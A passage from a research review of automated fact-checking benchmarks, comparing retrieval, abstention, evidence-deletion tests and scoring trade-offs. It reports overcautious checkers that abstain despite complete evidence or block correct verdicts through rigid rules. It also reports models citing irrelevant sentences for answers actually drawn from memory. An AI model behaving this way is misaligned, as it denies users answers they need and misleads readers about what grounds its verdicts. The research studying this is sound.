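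The reference evidence consists of questions and answers that annotators wrote using web pages. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, give an example for the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The question is whether the letter was genuine, and the answer is that it came from a website that makes up news about Apple.

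To score on AVeriTeC, a system needs adequate evidence as well as the right verdict. In the benchmark's 2025 public contest, a language model split the reference evidence into facts and measured how many of them the system's own evidence covered. A correct verdict counted only if the coverage passed a threshold. If the threshold were one half, a system that found one of four reference facts would get no credit for that claim, even if its verdict was right.

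The team CTU AIC won in 2025 with a score of 33.2%. Yoon and colleagues' HerO 2 came second with 27.1%, and the organisers' baseline scored 20.2%. These scores are low partly because the rules allowed only openly available models and one minute per claim. The evidence requirement probably matters more, since HerO 2's model gave the right verdict 69.2% of the time on a different set of AVeriTeC claims. As with FEVER, systems may also have lost some credit because they found good evidence that the annotators didn't use.

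The requirement can also reverse a ranking. Usmanova and colleagues retested the winning system and another entrant, SANCTUARY, with an older version of the score that compares wording. The winner scored 53.6% and SANCTUARY 22.0%, although SANCTUARY gave the right verdict more often (70.9% of the time, against 60.6% for the winner).

SkillCheck's 76.9% accuracy on verdicts alone is among the best results on the 500 development claims. Putta and colleagues' system, ClaimCheck, reached 76.4% a year earlier with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. A version with a model eight times larger got 76.0% on a sample of 100 claims. Letting the small model reason in writing before answering made much more difference, raising accuracy from 54% to 75% on a sample of the same size. Without any evidence, the small model got 52.0%, below the 61% that a program would get by always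 answering "refuted".

### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

In a November 2026 study, Pavlíček and colleagues tried to find the step at which errors arise. They used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, a successor with deliberately tricky claims, and 100 from AVeriTeC. They used one model, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, for all the main work.

The first test made the search trivially easy. Each Wikipedia benchmark had a store of about 50 passages, each of which was reference evidence for at least one claim, while each AVeriTeC claim had a store containing only its own questions and answers. A single search then returned complete reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

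The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Its most common error on claims with reference evidence was to answer "not enough evidence" when the annotators had chosen "supported" or "refuted". It made this error 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the model had the complete reference evidence.

The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33 cases, often seemingly because it required stronger proof than the annotators did. For example, it did not treat evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. That is defensible, since a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the disagreement was also about what "refuted" means rather than about the facts. The evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model treated this as showing nothing about the event itself.

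In the other 18 cases, the model chose a true-or-false verdict or judged the evidence to be conflicting, and an automatic rule then changed the verdict to "not enough evidence", as happened with the Labor Day claim. The most damaging rule looks for reporting verbs in a claim and checks whether the evidence establishes who said what, and when. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared". It also blocked a correct verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would have got.

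The verb rule is a defect in one system and would be easy to repair. But a developer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have blamed an overcautious model or a poor search, and spent money fixing the wrong part. The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies. The reasons for the 15 abstentions are less certain because another language model, Claude, proposed the categories and no independent reader validated them.

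### Searching the full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same claims against the full collections, which held 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the two FEVER benchmarks and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Small store, one search | Full collection, one search | The same search, run again | Full collection, agent |
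|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

The agent made between eight and eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search. On the Wikipedia benchmarks, it did no better than a second run of the single search. On AVeriTeC, it was six points ahead of the single search's first run, but with 100 claims the margin of error runs from three points behind to fifteen ahead. In a further test on 714 fresh Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%. The design that checks whether its results are sufficient gained one to four points in a later, more carefully controlled run, still far less than the loss from using larger collections.

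The agent's extra searching did not bring the model more of the reference evidence. Of the 66 FEVER claims that had reference evidence, the agent's final selection was complete for 43 and the single search's for 54. The agent had found complete evidence for 48 claims, slightly fewer than the single search, and then discarded some of it. A nine-billion-parameter model may not be very good at directing a search, so these results are weak evidence about agents built on the strongest models.

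Accuracy fell for different reasons on the different benchmarks. On Wikipedia, almost all of the loss was on claims labelled "not enough evidence". The full collection supplied pages related to these claims, and the model then judged the claims true or false. On AVeriTeC, the evidence was often missing from the collection or not found by the search. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 claims. The collection contained all of the cited pages for only 39 of those claims, and the single search returned all of them for six. Some of the 29-point drop on AVeriTeC may instead have come from harder reading, because the model also went from reading annotators' tidy answers to reading raw web text.

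Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, report a better result for elaborate search. Their agent starts with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things (such as a "founded by" link between a company and a person), and turns to the web if the graph is not sufficient. It beat several leading methods by more than five points in balanced accuracy, the average recall across the verdicts. This doesn't contradict Pavlíček and colleagues, whose agents searched the same collection as the single search. An agent may be worth the extra computation when it can reach a kind of source that the plain search cannot. For the Acme claim, a knowledge graph makes it easy to follow links from the company to its founder to the founder's birthplace.

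### When retrieved evidence is worse than none

Usmanova and colleagues compared nine systems on four benchmarks in August 2026. Besides AVeriTeC, they used SciFact (biomedical claims written by experts), ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia) and ClimateCheck (social media posts about climate checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts). They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, with either passages from a word-matching search or the reference evidence. The reference evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the benchmark and model size.

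The models were also tested without any evidence. Compared with that baseline, the retrieved passages raised scores on AVeriTeC by 7 points for the larger Llama model and 22 for the smaller, but lowered them on ClimateCheck by 19 and 24 points. In a smaller test on AVeriTeC, the score of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, dropped even more.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
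|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One word-matching search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search when the model asked for one | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Reference evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Most of the differences in this table are small in absolute terms. Reference evidence beat no evidence by four claims on AVeriTeC and by one on ClimateCheck. The exception is the drop from 81.0% to 38.1%, a net loss of 27 claims out of 63, which is far too large to be due to chance.

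This is partly because the searches returned the wrong passages. ClimateCheck posts and scientific abstracts share very few words. For a post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", the search found an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature. A closely related page that doesn't address the claim can be more harmful than an irrelevant one. One AVeriTeC claim was that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search found a page reporting 70% for a different arm of the trial, and the system wrongly labelled the claim "refuted".

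The prompt's instructions probably affect the scores too. Usmanova and colleagues' prompts for the Llama models define each verdict by what the evidence shows. A model that follows such a prompt closely and receives irrelevant passages should answer "not enough evidence", even if it would have correctly called the claim false without them. The benchmark counts that answer as wrong. Usmanova and colleagues found that language models overused this verdict on the scientific and informal benchmarks. They don't break down Opus's verdicts, but the same behavior would explain why a strong model lost so much on AVeriTeC while the weaker Llama models gained.

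"No evidence" is also a misleading name for the condition that did so well, because the model could still draw on what it learned in training. The claims in these benchmarks are old enough for many of them to have been discussed in its training data, unlike a newly generated falsehood. For new claims, poor retrieval might still be harmful, but answering without retrieval would do much worse than 81%.

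Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which agrees with the losses that Pavlíček and colleagues measured on the full AVeriTeC collection. But the gain from using reference evidence probably overstates how much a better search could help. AVeriTeC's annotators wrote the reference answers with the verdict in mind, so those answers are more directly relevant than any pages a search engine can return.

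Which retrieval method works better also depends on the collection. On SciFact, the search component of the 2025 contest winner found 73% of the relevant abstracts within its first five results, against 22% for simple word matching, but on AVeriTeC, word matching did better. SANCTUARY's macro-F1 ranged from 70% on SciFact to 31% on ClimateCheck, so its score on either one would have been a poor guide to its score on the other.

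### Evidence order, larger models and extra roles

A model can also fail to use evidence in its prompt. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed reference evidence at eleven depths in irrelevant text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They tested five open models on three benchmarks with prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle, and it tended to fall as prompts got longer.

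The effect was large for some models. On one of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62% from the claim alone and 82% with the evidence and no filler. With the evidence halfway through the longest prompt, it scored 52%, so poorly placed evidence was also worse than none. The newer and larger Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and on average it stayed above its claim-only score at every position. Long prompts may therefore be becoming less of a problem, though filler about llamas is easier to ignore than retrieved passages on the same subject as the claim.

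A developer with more computing power could use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Every system received the same evidence for a claim, which mixed the reference answers with answers written for other claims, and could not search for more.

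The nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 was right on 186 claims. A majority vote over five readings, each with the passages in a different order, raised this to 196. The 27-billion-parameter version was right on only 156. In the multi-role procedure, two roles proposed findings with quotations, a third judged what each quotation established, and a program worked out the verdict. This procedure was right on between 153 and 164 claims, depending on which models filled the roles. Using the procedure's verdict where it reached one, and the smaller model's verdict otherwise, gave 195, about the same as the majority vote and with a similar amount of computation.

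The larger model did worse because it abstained more. One claim named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The small model labelled the claim "supported", as the annotators had, and the larger one labelled it "not enough evidence". When the larger model gave a decisive verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the small one, so it would be the better checker for some uses.

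This doesn't show that small models are better at fact-checking, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt using the small model, compressed all the models to save memory and turned off their written reasoning. The multi-role procedure also failed on some claims because of its own rules. For example, the evidence supplied with the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP gave three figures between 8% and 11%. Three different models correctly refuted the claim when asked directly, but every version of the procedure abstained. The version that the researchers examined closely abstained because its rules required a numerical comparison to cover a period stated in the claim, and the claim didn't state one.

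### What the benchmarks leave out

Almost all of these results are for claims in English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages and found significant gaps between languages, with particularly weak performance in underrepresented ones. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. That accuracy must refer to the claims it answered, so it was right on about 42% of the total. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 62.7% accurate but declined only 10%, so it was right on about 56%. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest models may well have narrowed the gaps.

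The benchmarks also favour claims that can be checked. Saju and colleagues removed claims that contained too little information to assess. AVeriTeC takes its claims from articles in which fact-checkers had already reached a conclusion, and FEVER's annotators based theirs on Wikipedia. A rumour that a newsroom investigated and dropped because it found nothing would not appear in any of these datasets. The accuracy figures therefore apply to claims that somebody managed to check, and nobody knows what share of machine-written falsehoods such claims make up.

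A system can score well without using the evidence. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on ClimateCheck using only the words of the claims. It got 60% right, while the two contest systems, which did use evidence, got 37% and 40%. Many of the answers can evidently be predicted from the wording of the claims.

Leaked evidence is a more serious problem because a system can copy a fact-checker's conclusion from it and appear to have weighed the evidence itself. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, a large benchmark that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with search engine results, and found leaked evidence for about 70% of the false claims. Models that they trained on the PolitiFact and Snopes claims in MultiFC relied on leaked evidence. The researchers also surveyed ten datasets of real misinformation. Two had evidence that was sufficient but leaked, five had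 evidence that was free of leaks but insufficient, and three had neither quality.

AVeriTeC, released the following year, was meant to avoid this by giving each claim a publication date and having annotators use only older pages, as they were supposed to do. Researchers who search the live web can apply the same limit, as Putta and colleagues did with ClaimCheck. They also tested GPT-4o with a search tool that had no such limit, and it often retrieved the fact-checks that AVeriTeC's verdicts came from.

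A date limit excludes those articles but not earlier checks of the same rumour. The page in Yoon and colleagues' Connery example describes a "purported" letter that reached the internet in June 2011, and HerO 2's summary of the page identifies the letter as satire, so somebody had evidently investigated it already. The shark claim would have the same problem. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that AVeriTeC's annotated answers can also contain a paraphrase of a fact-checker's conclusion. A system that receives these answers as evidence gets help that no real user could give it.

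A date limit also cannot remove what a model learned in training. Opus 4.8 scored 81% without any evidence, which might reflect general knowledge, having read the fact-checks, or both, and the test cannot separate them. AVeriTeC has therefore closed the most obvious leak but not the others. To rule out memory, researchers need claims made after the model's training ended.

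## Tests of whether systems notice that evidence is missing

If a verdict depends on a passage, deleting the passage should change the verdict to "not enough evidence". Suppose a checker reads a document with numbered sentences, labels the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as supported, and cites sentence 1. A researcher deletes sentence 1 and runs the checker again. If no other sentence shows where the band formed, the checker should answer "not enough evidence". If it repeats "supported" and cites an irrelevant sentence, it didn't need sentence 1 to reach that verdict. It may have learned the answer in training, relied on a cue in the claim's wording, or guessed.

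An ordinary accuracy score cannot show whether a system relied on the evidence or on what it learned in training, because the first verdict was correct either way. The difference matters for machine-written falsehoods, since a model's training data contains nothing about a newly invented event.

Deleting a sentence may not remove the evidence, because documents can repeat information. If sentence 4 also mentions London, "supported" is still the right verdict. Researchers can deal with this by asking people whether the remaining text is enough, or by continuing to delete text until little is left.

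### Deleting a word, a phrase or a sentence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of test in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. From FEVER and two other Wikipedia benchmarks, they took claims that three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had all labelled correctly. Software then removed either a whole sentence of the evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date or an adjective, leaving the rest grammatical. Human annotators judged, without using their own knowledge, whether the remaining text still settled the claim.

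The researchers collected 1,000 cases in which all three models treated the shortened evidence as sufficient. The annotators disagreed in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases all three models answered that the evidence had become insufficient, and there the annotators agreed 972 times. So the models were nearly always right when they all noticed a gap, but they missed many gaps. (The 43% is not a general miss rate, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases according to how the models had voted.)

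The models noticed 63% of the important gaps left when the software deleted dates, but only 21% of those left when it deleted adverbs. One claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. With "heavily" deleted, the evidence shows only that he revised it. Many readers would still accept that evidence, so the 21% is less serious than it looks. Missing sentences are more worrying, because on HoVer, a benchmark whose claims need facts from several articles, the annotators found an important gap in 156 of the 200 sentence deletions that all three models had accepted.

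Training on examples with deleted evidence raised BERT's macro-F1 on the HoVer part of the test from 58% to 75%. Scores on ordinary fact-checking also rose slightly. Among the models without this training, ALBERT was the best at noticing missing evidence and the worst at recognising evidence that was still sufficient, while BERT was the reverse.

### Deleting whatever the model cites

These models are tiny by current standards. Deng, Cao and colleagues ran a tougher version on newer ones in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (September 2026). The model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and lists the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds. They used only claims that the full document could support or refute, so a good checker should start with a high score and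 drop to around zero.

The table gives the share of FEVER claims on which each model returned the original correct verdict, calculated from Deng and colleagues' scores.

| Model | Full document | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
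| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary extra training | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The middle column overstates the problem. The four untrained models cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so the first deletion often left good evidence in place. The last column is more informative, and the models differ greatly in it.

On the other three benchmarks, which cover scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen all lost more than 96% of their initial accuracy by the fourth round. Llama kept about 7% of its accuracy on two of them and 27% on the climate claims. Persistent verdicts were mainly a problem for Llama, and for GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia facts, so Deng and colleagues seem to overstate this when they conclude that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence provided. None of these was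 a leading model in September 2026, and it would be useful to repeat the test on one that was.

The most striking row is for ordinary extra training, in which the examples always included the evidence and never had "not enough evidence" as the answer. The model therefore had no reason to use that verdict. This explains why it kept choosing between "supported" and "refuted", but not why it kept choosing correctly. It may have relied on memory. It may also have relied on the wording of the claims, since Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on FEVER could often give the right label without the evidence. This training would look very successful if accuracy were the only measure.

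REAL, Deng and colleagues' training method, shows the model each claim twice: once with the full document, where the right answer is the verdict and its evidence, and once with the evidence removed, where the right answer is "not enough evidence". Because annotators often mark only some of the useful sentences, three other models vote on which further sentences to remove. The researchers trained the model on FEVER alone, but what it learned carried over to the other benchmarks, where it lost at least 92% of its accuracy after one deletion and all of it after four.

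REAL can make a model less accurate than ordinary training does when the evidence is complete, which the comparison with untrained models doesn't show. On the climate claims, Llama with REAL was right 75% of the time with full evidence, compared with 84% after ordinary training. On the other benchmarks, the two were within about a point. The test also closely resembles the training. It contains no claims that were unsettled to begin with, so it doesn't show how well REAL handles a document that is on the right subject but doesn't quite settle the claim.

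### Corrupted evidence in four languages

Evidence can also be present but damaged. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, used 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-check from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged it in four ways:

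- deleting random sentences
- deleting the sentences most similar to the claim
- replacing sentences with unrelated ones
- altering details in the sentences most similar to the claim

Each kind of damage affected either 40% or 70% of the relevant sentences. The checkers in this November 2026 study were again small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Altering details did the most harm, cutting Llama's score on the English claims from 80% with intact evidence to 22% at the lower strength and 17% at the higher one. Deleting 40% of the most similar sentences lowered it only to 56%. In German, replacing 40% of the sentences with unrelated ones made little difference (71% to 67%).

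Shah counted only "refuted" as correct in these scores. If the decisive sentence is gone, "not enough evidence" is the right answer, yet it counts as an error. If an altered figure now agrees with the claim, "supported" is a correct reading of bad evidence, but it also counts as an error. The German percentages correspond to counts out of 190, so a score of 71% means 134 claims were counted as correct, although only 109 of the German claims are labelled "refuted". The scores are therefore best read as how often the model said "refuted", and a fall in them can include correct answers as well as mistakes.

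Shah also had two stronger models grade each explanation only on how well it used the evidence supplied. As Llama's English score fell from 80% to 17%, its grade from one of these models, DeepSeek R1, fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suggests that the graders underestimate the damage, but Llama may equally have reasoned about as well as before from evidence that had changed.

With intact evidence, Llama labeled only 25% of the Greek claims and 18% of the Romanian ones "refuted", although that was the correct label for about 85% and 90% of them, respectively. Translating the claims into English raised Llama's figures to 64% and 51%. Even complete evidence may not help a small model much if it reads the claim's language poorly.

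Llama 3.1 8B seems to behave in opposite ways in the two studies, keeping its verdicts in one and abandoning them in the other. The results are compatible if the model follows evidence that addresses the claim and keeps its existing verdict when the evidence doesn't address it.

### What counts as sufficient

Deletion tests remove evidence deliberately, but ordinary searches often miss evidence too. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such gaps in question answering in *Sufficient Context*. They call a set of passages sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer, whether or not the passages are true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

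A program can apply this definition to new questions because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort the questions in three benchmarks. In one of them, even the passages supplied with the benchmark were insufficient for 55% of the questions.

Supplying passages made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. They still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient passages. Some of those answers came from training alone, while others were lucky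 guesses at yes-or-no questions or combined a fragment of the passages with information learned in training.

Lucky guesses probably matter even more in fact-checking, because every claim is in effect a yes-or-no question and some benchmarks, such as AVeriTeC, contain far more refuted claims than supported ones.

### Scores on the two uncertain verdicts

Systems do very badly on real claims whose correct label is "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest scored above 0.1 on either class. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4.2% of the 1,000 test claims (42) had not enough evidence and 1.7% (17) had conflicting evidence. A score of 0.1 would therefore mean credit for at most four claims in the first class and one in the second.

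The 2026 contest allowed commercial models and used claims that combine text with images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report scores by verdict in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, and the table converts these scores into numbers of claims.

| System | Main model | Overall score | "Not enough evidence" (21 claims) | "Conflicting evidence" (7 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
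| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 3 | 0 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.24 | 1 | 0 |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.11 | 4 | 0 |

A sixth team, fv, scored 0.16 overall and got none of the 28 right. The results show no real sign of progress, even with much stronger models. The baseline did best on "not enough evidence" and worst overall, though with only 21 claims the ranking means little.

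Systems could abstain correctly and still score low in both contests, because the contests also required adequate evidence. In their comparison of roles and model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues removed that obstacle by supplying the reference evidence. Four single models each recognised between 33 and 42 of the 45 claims that lacked enough evidence.

They did so largely by using the label often. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 answered "not enough evidence" 93 times and was right 33 times, a precision of 35%. The larger Qwen answered it 151 times and was right 38 times, or 25%. As in the earlier tests on small stores, models often abstained even when they had complete evidence. Conflicting evidence was much harder to recognise, and the four models each identified between none and seven of the 45 claims that had it.

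### Why these verdicts are hard

One cause is a lack of examples. The training set for the image-and-text contest has 793 claims, of which about 18 are labelled "not enough evidence" and six "conflicting evidence". A system that never used either label would lose very little of its overall score, so developers have little reason to work on them.

Some benchmarks construct examples in which evidence is missing. *Check-COVID* (2023) pairs a claim with a sentence from the relevant scientific abstract that annotators had not chosen as evidence. The sentence is on the right topic but does not settle the claim. Such pairs are a useful test, but they are less like real fact-checking, in which a checker has searched widely, has found several partial answers and must decide whether to stop.

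Annotators also disagree about where the boundary lies, as the claim about Shakira's citizenship showed. FEVER's annotators scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the 2025 AVeriTeC test set, one annotator collected evidence and gave a verdict, and another gave a verdict from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, the claim went to new annotators for a second round, and the organisers discarded it if they disagreed too. Discarding these claims makes the remaining labels more reliable, but probably removes many of the claims that are hardest to judge.

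Labelling evidence as conflicting also requires judging what a speaker left out. One claim in AVeriTeC is that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions "in previous years". Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but an estimate at the time showed carbon dioxide emissions rising 3.4% in 2018. The annotators labelled the claim as conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, though a model could read every figure correctly and still answer "supported".

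Models can make the opposite mistake and treat a claim as contradicted when the evidence does not mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks a language model's encyclopedic knowledge, had to add an explicit rule that missing evidence alone never makes a claim "refuted". Without the rule, the checking model overcounted false claims. The rule is stricter than probability theory requires, since a lack of reports of an earthquake in a capital city is evidence that none happened. But it is sensible for a model that is given only a few passages and no information about how thorough the search was.

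### When a remembered answer is right

The remaining cause is memory. Pavlíček and colleagues gave two of their models only passages that annotators had written for other claims. The smaller Qwen still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 43 of 300 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference label. The larger one did so on 21 claims, and 17 matched. Choosing between the two verdicts at random would have matched about 35% of the time, so these were mostly not guesses.

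Some of them may not have come from memory, because some of the supposedly unrelated passages may have been relevant. Other passages only looked relevant. For example, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and a passage about a different story mentioned a prank website called React 365. The multi-role procedure concluded from this that the vegan claim came from a prank website, and judged the claim refuted.

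Deng and colleagues looked for signs in Llama's internal state, a long list of numbers, that it was relying on memory. On three of the four benchmarks, deleting evidence made this state more like the one Llama had with no documents at all. This fits the memory explanation but doesn't establish it, since a prompt with less evidence would naturally resemble a prompt with none.

It is debatable whether answering from memory is a fault when the answer is right. Someone who asks whether Queen formed in London wants to know the answer, and a checker that refuses because one sentence of evidence is missing does not help them. A model's memory also comes from documents, and on some benchmarks strong models do better from memory than with a poor search.

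The objection is that nobody can inspect the model's memory. A reader can open a cited page and see that it is old, satirical or about somebody else, but cannot check a remembered answer this way. If the model cites sentence 7 for an answer it remembered, the explanation is neither grounded nor faithful, and the reader will trust the verdict for a bad reason. Memory is also least useful for new rumours, which are what most need checking. A correct answer about Queen is weak evidence of how the same system will handle a new rumour, and the system will still answer regardless of the evidence.

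The problem therefore seems to be that systems present remembered answers as findings from the documents. A system could instead report that its sources do not settle the claim, and add that the model rates the claim as true from general knowledge. The four standard verdicts do not allow this answer, so benchmarks force systems either to omit useful general knowledge or to present it as if it came from the documents.

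### What abstaining costs

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 30 cannot be settled with the available evidence. System A gives a true-or-false verdict on all 100, of which 60 are right, 10 are wrong and 30 have no basis. System B withholds a verdict on 40 claims and gets 50 right and 10 wrong. A's verdicts are right 60% of the time, compared with 83% for B's. Using B instead of A loses 10 correct verdicts and avoids 30 that are wrong or baseless.

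Suppose a correct verdict scores one point, a withheld verdict scores zero, and a wrong verdict loses *c* points. A then scores 60 − 40*c* and B scores 50 − 10*c*, so B scores higher when *c* is above one third.

| Cost of a bad verdict | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 | 49 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | −140 | 0 |
| 10 | −340 | −50 |

A suits a journalist who checks every verdict before publishing, because a wrong verdict wastes only a few minutes. B suits someone who wants a quick answer and won't check it. B also suits a social network that attaches labels automatically, unless its operators think a false label does more than five times as much harm as a correct one does good. In that case, they should use neither system without human review.

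Withholding a verdict may have a drawback, even apart from how readers take "unsure". If someone must check B's 40 unanswered claims by hand, and each check deducts half a point, B loses 20 points and is better only when *c* is above 1.

In a real example, the smaller of the two Qwen models gave 153 correct decisive verdicts and 50 wrong ones on Pavlíček and colleagues' 300 claims, and the larger gave 118 correct and 28 wrong. By the same arithmetic, if withholding a verdict does no harm, the larger model is preferable only if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

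A benchmark can easily rank the wrong system first. If B withheld its verdict on all 30 unsettled claims, it would have 80 correct labels to A's 60. But only about four in 100 claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test set are labelled "not enough evidence". With that mix and the same success rates on the other claims, A would get about 82% right and B about 73%. B would score higher only if more than one claim in eight could not be settled. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes poor abstention partly to training that maximises benchmark performance, and these scores show how such training could discourage abstention.

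Developers can set up a system differently for different users. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a proposed method for checking short videos, abstains if it runs out of material before the evidence it has selected reaches a set threshold of sufficiency. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil and Serpedin (2026) tested six models on scientific claims and questions. They found that accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but that withholding the least confident answers cut errors substantially. Moving such a threshold makes a system like A more like B.

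Confidence and sufficiency are each imperfect guides to when a system should abstain. A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose the many correct answers that Joren and colleagues observed in such cases, so they combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right. On one benchmark, with Gemini 1.5 Pro answering about 70% of the questions, this raised the share of correct answers by more than five percentage points over confidence alone. On a harder benchmark, where the smaller Gemma model was right only 18% of the time, adding the sufficiency label made no difference.

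## When the sources found are false, machine-written or out of date

A checker can reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because its sources are wrong. Glockner and colleagues checked 100 false claims from MultiFC by hand. Of these, 40 had supporting pages, and most of those pages were themselves misinformation. Only 15 had refuting evidence that did not come from an earlier fact-check, so a checker that followed the majority of what it found could easily have reached the wrong verdict.

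The sample left out claims with obvious leaked evidence, so it probably resembles new rumours more than famous ones. The researchers also cite a study of Arabic claims in which more documents agreed with the false claims than disagreed with them.

### Five copies against one good source

Suppose someone asks whether a town council voted to close the library, and the search returns six pages. Five carry the story that it did, all copied from one anonymous post. The sixth is the council's minutes, which record that the motion failed.

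A checker that counts pages finds five for the claim and one against, and answers "supported". A more careful checker would weigh the strength of each source. Suppose each of the five pages is twice as likely to carry the story if it is true as if it is false, and the minutes are 20 times as likely to record a failed motion if the motion failed as if it passed. If the odds start even, the verdict depends on how many of the five pages are independent reports.

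| How the checker treats the five pages | Odds that the council voted to close the library | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 2⁵ ÷ 20 = 1.6 | 62% |
| Two independent reports and three copies | 2² ÷ 20 = 0.2 | 17% |
| One report and four copies | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 | 9% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the only error in the first row is counting copies as independent reports. A language model could rewrite the post 20 times in a few minutes. A checker that counted each rewrite as an independent report would assign the false story a probability above 99.99%, despite the evidence in the meeting minutes.

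A copy deserves some weight of its own if it adds information, as when an editor telephones the council before reprinting the story. But rewriting makes copies hard to recognise. In Jiao and colleagues' test, two recent Claude models accepted most claims that rested on a single origin once every page had the same neutral style.

### Claims that only one page covers

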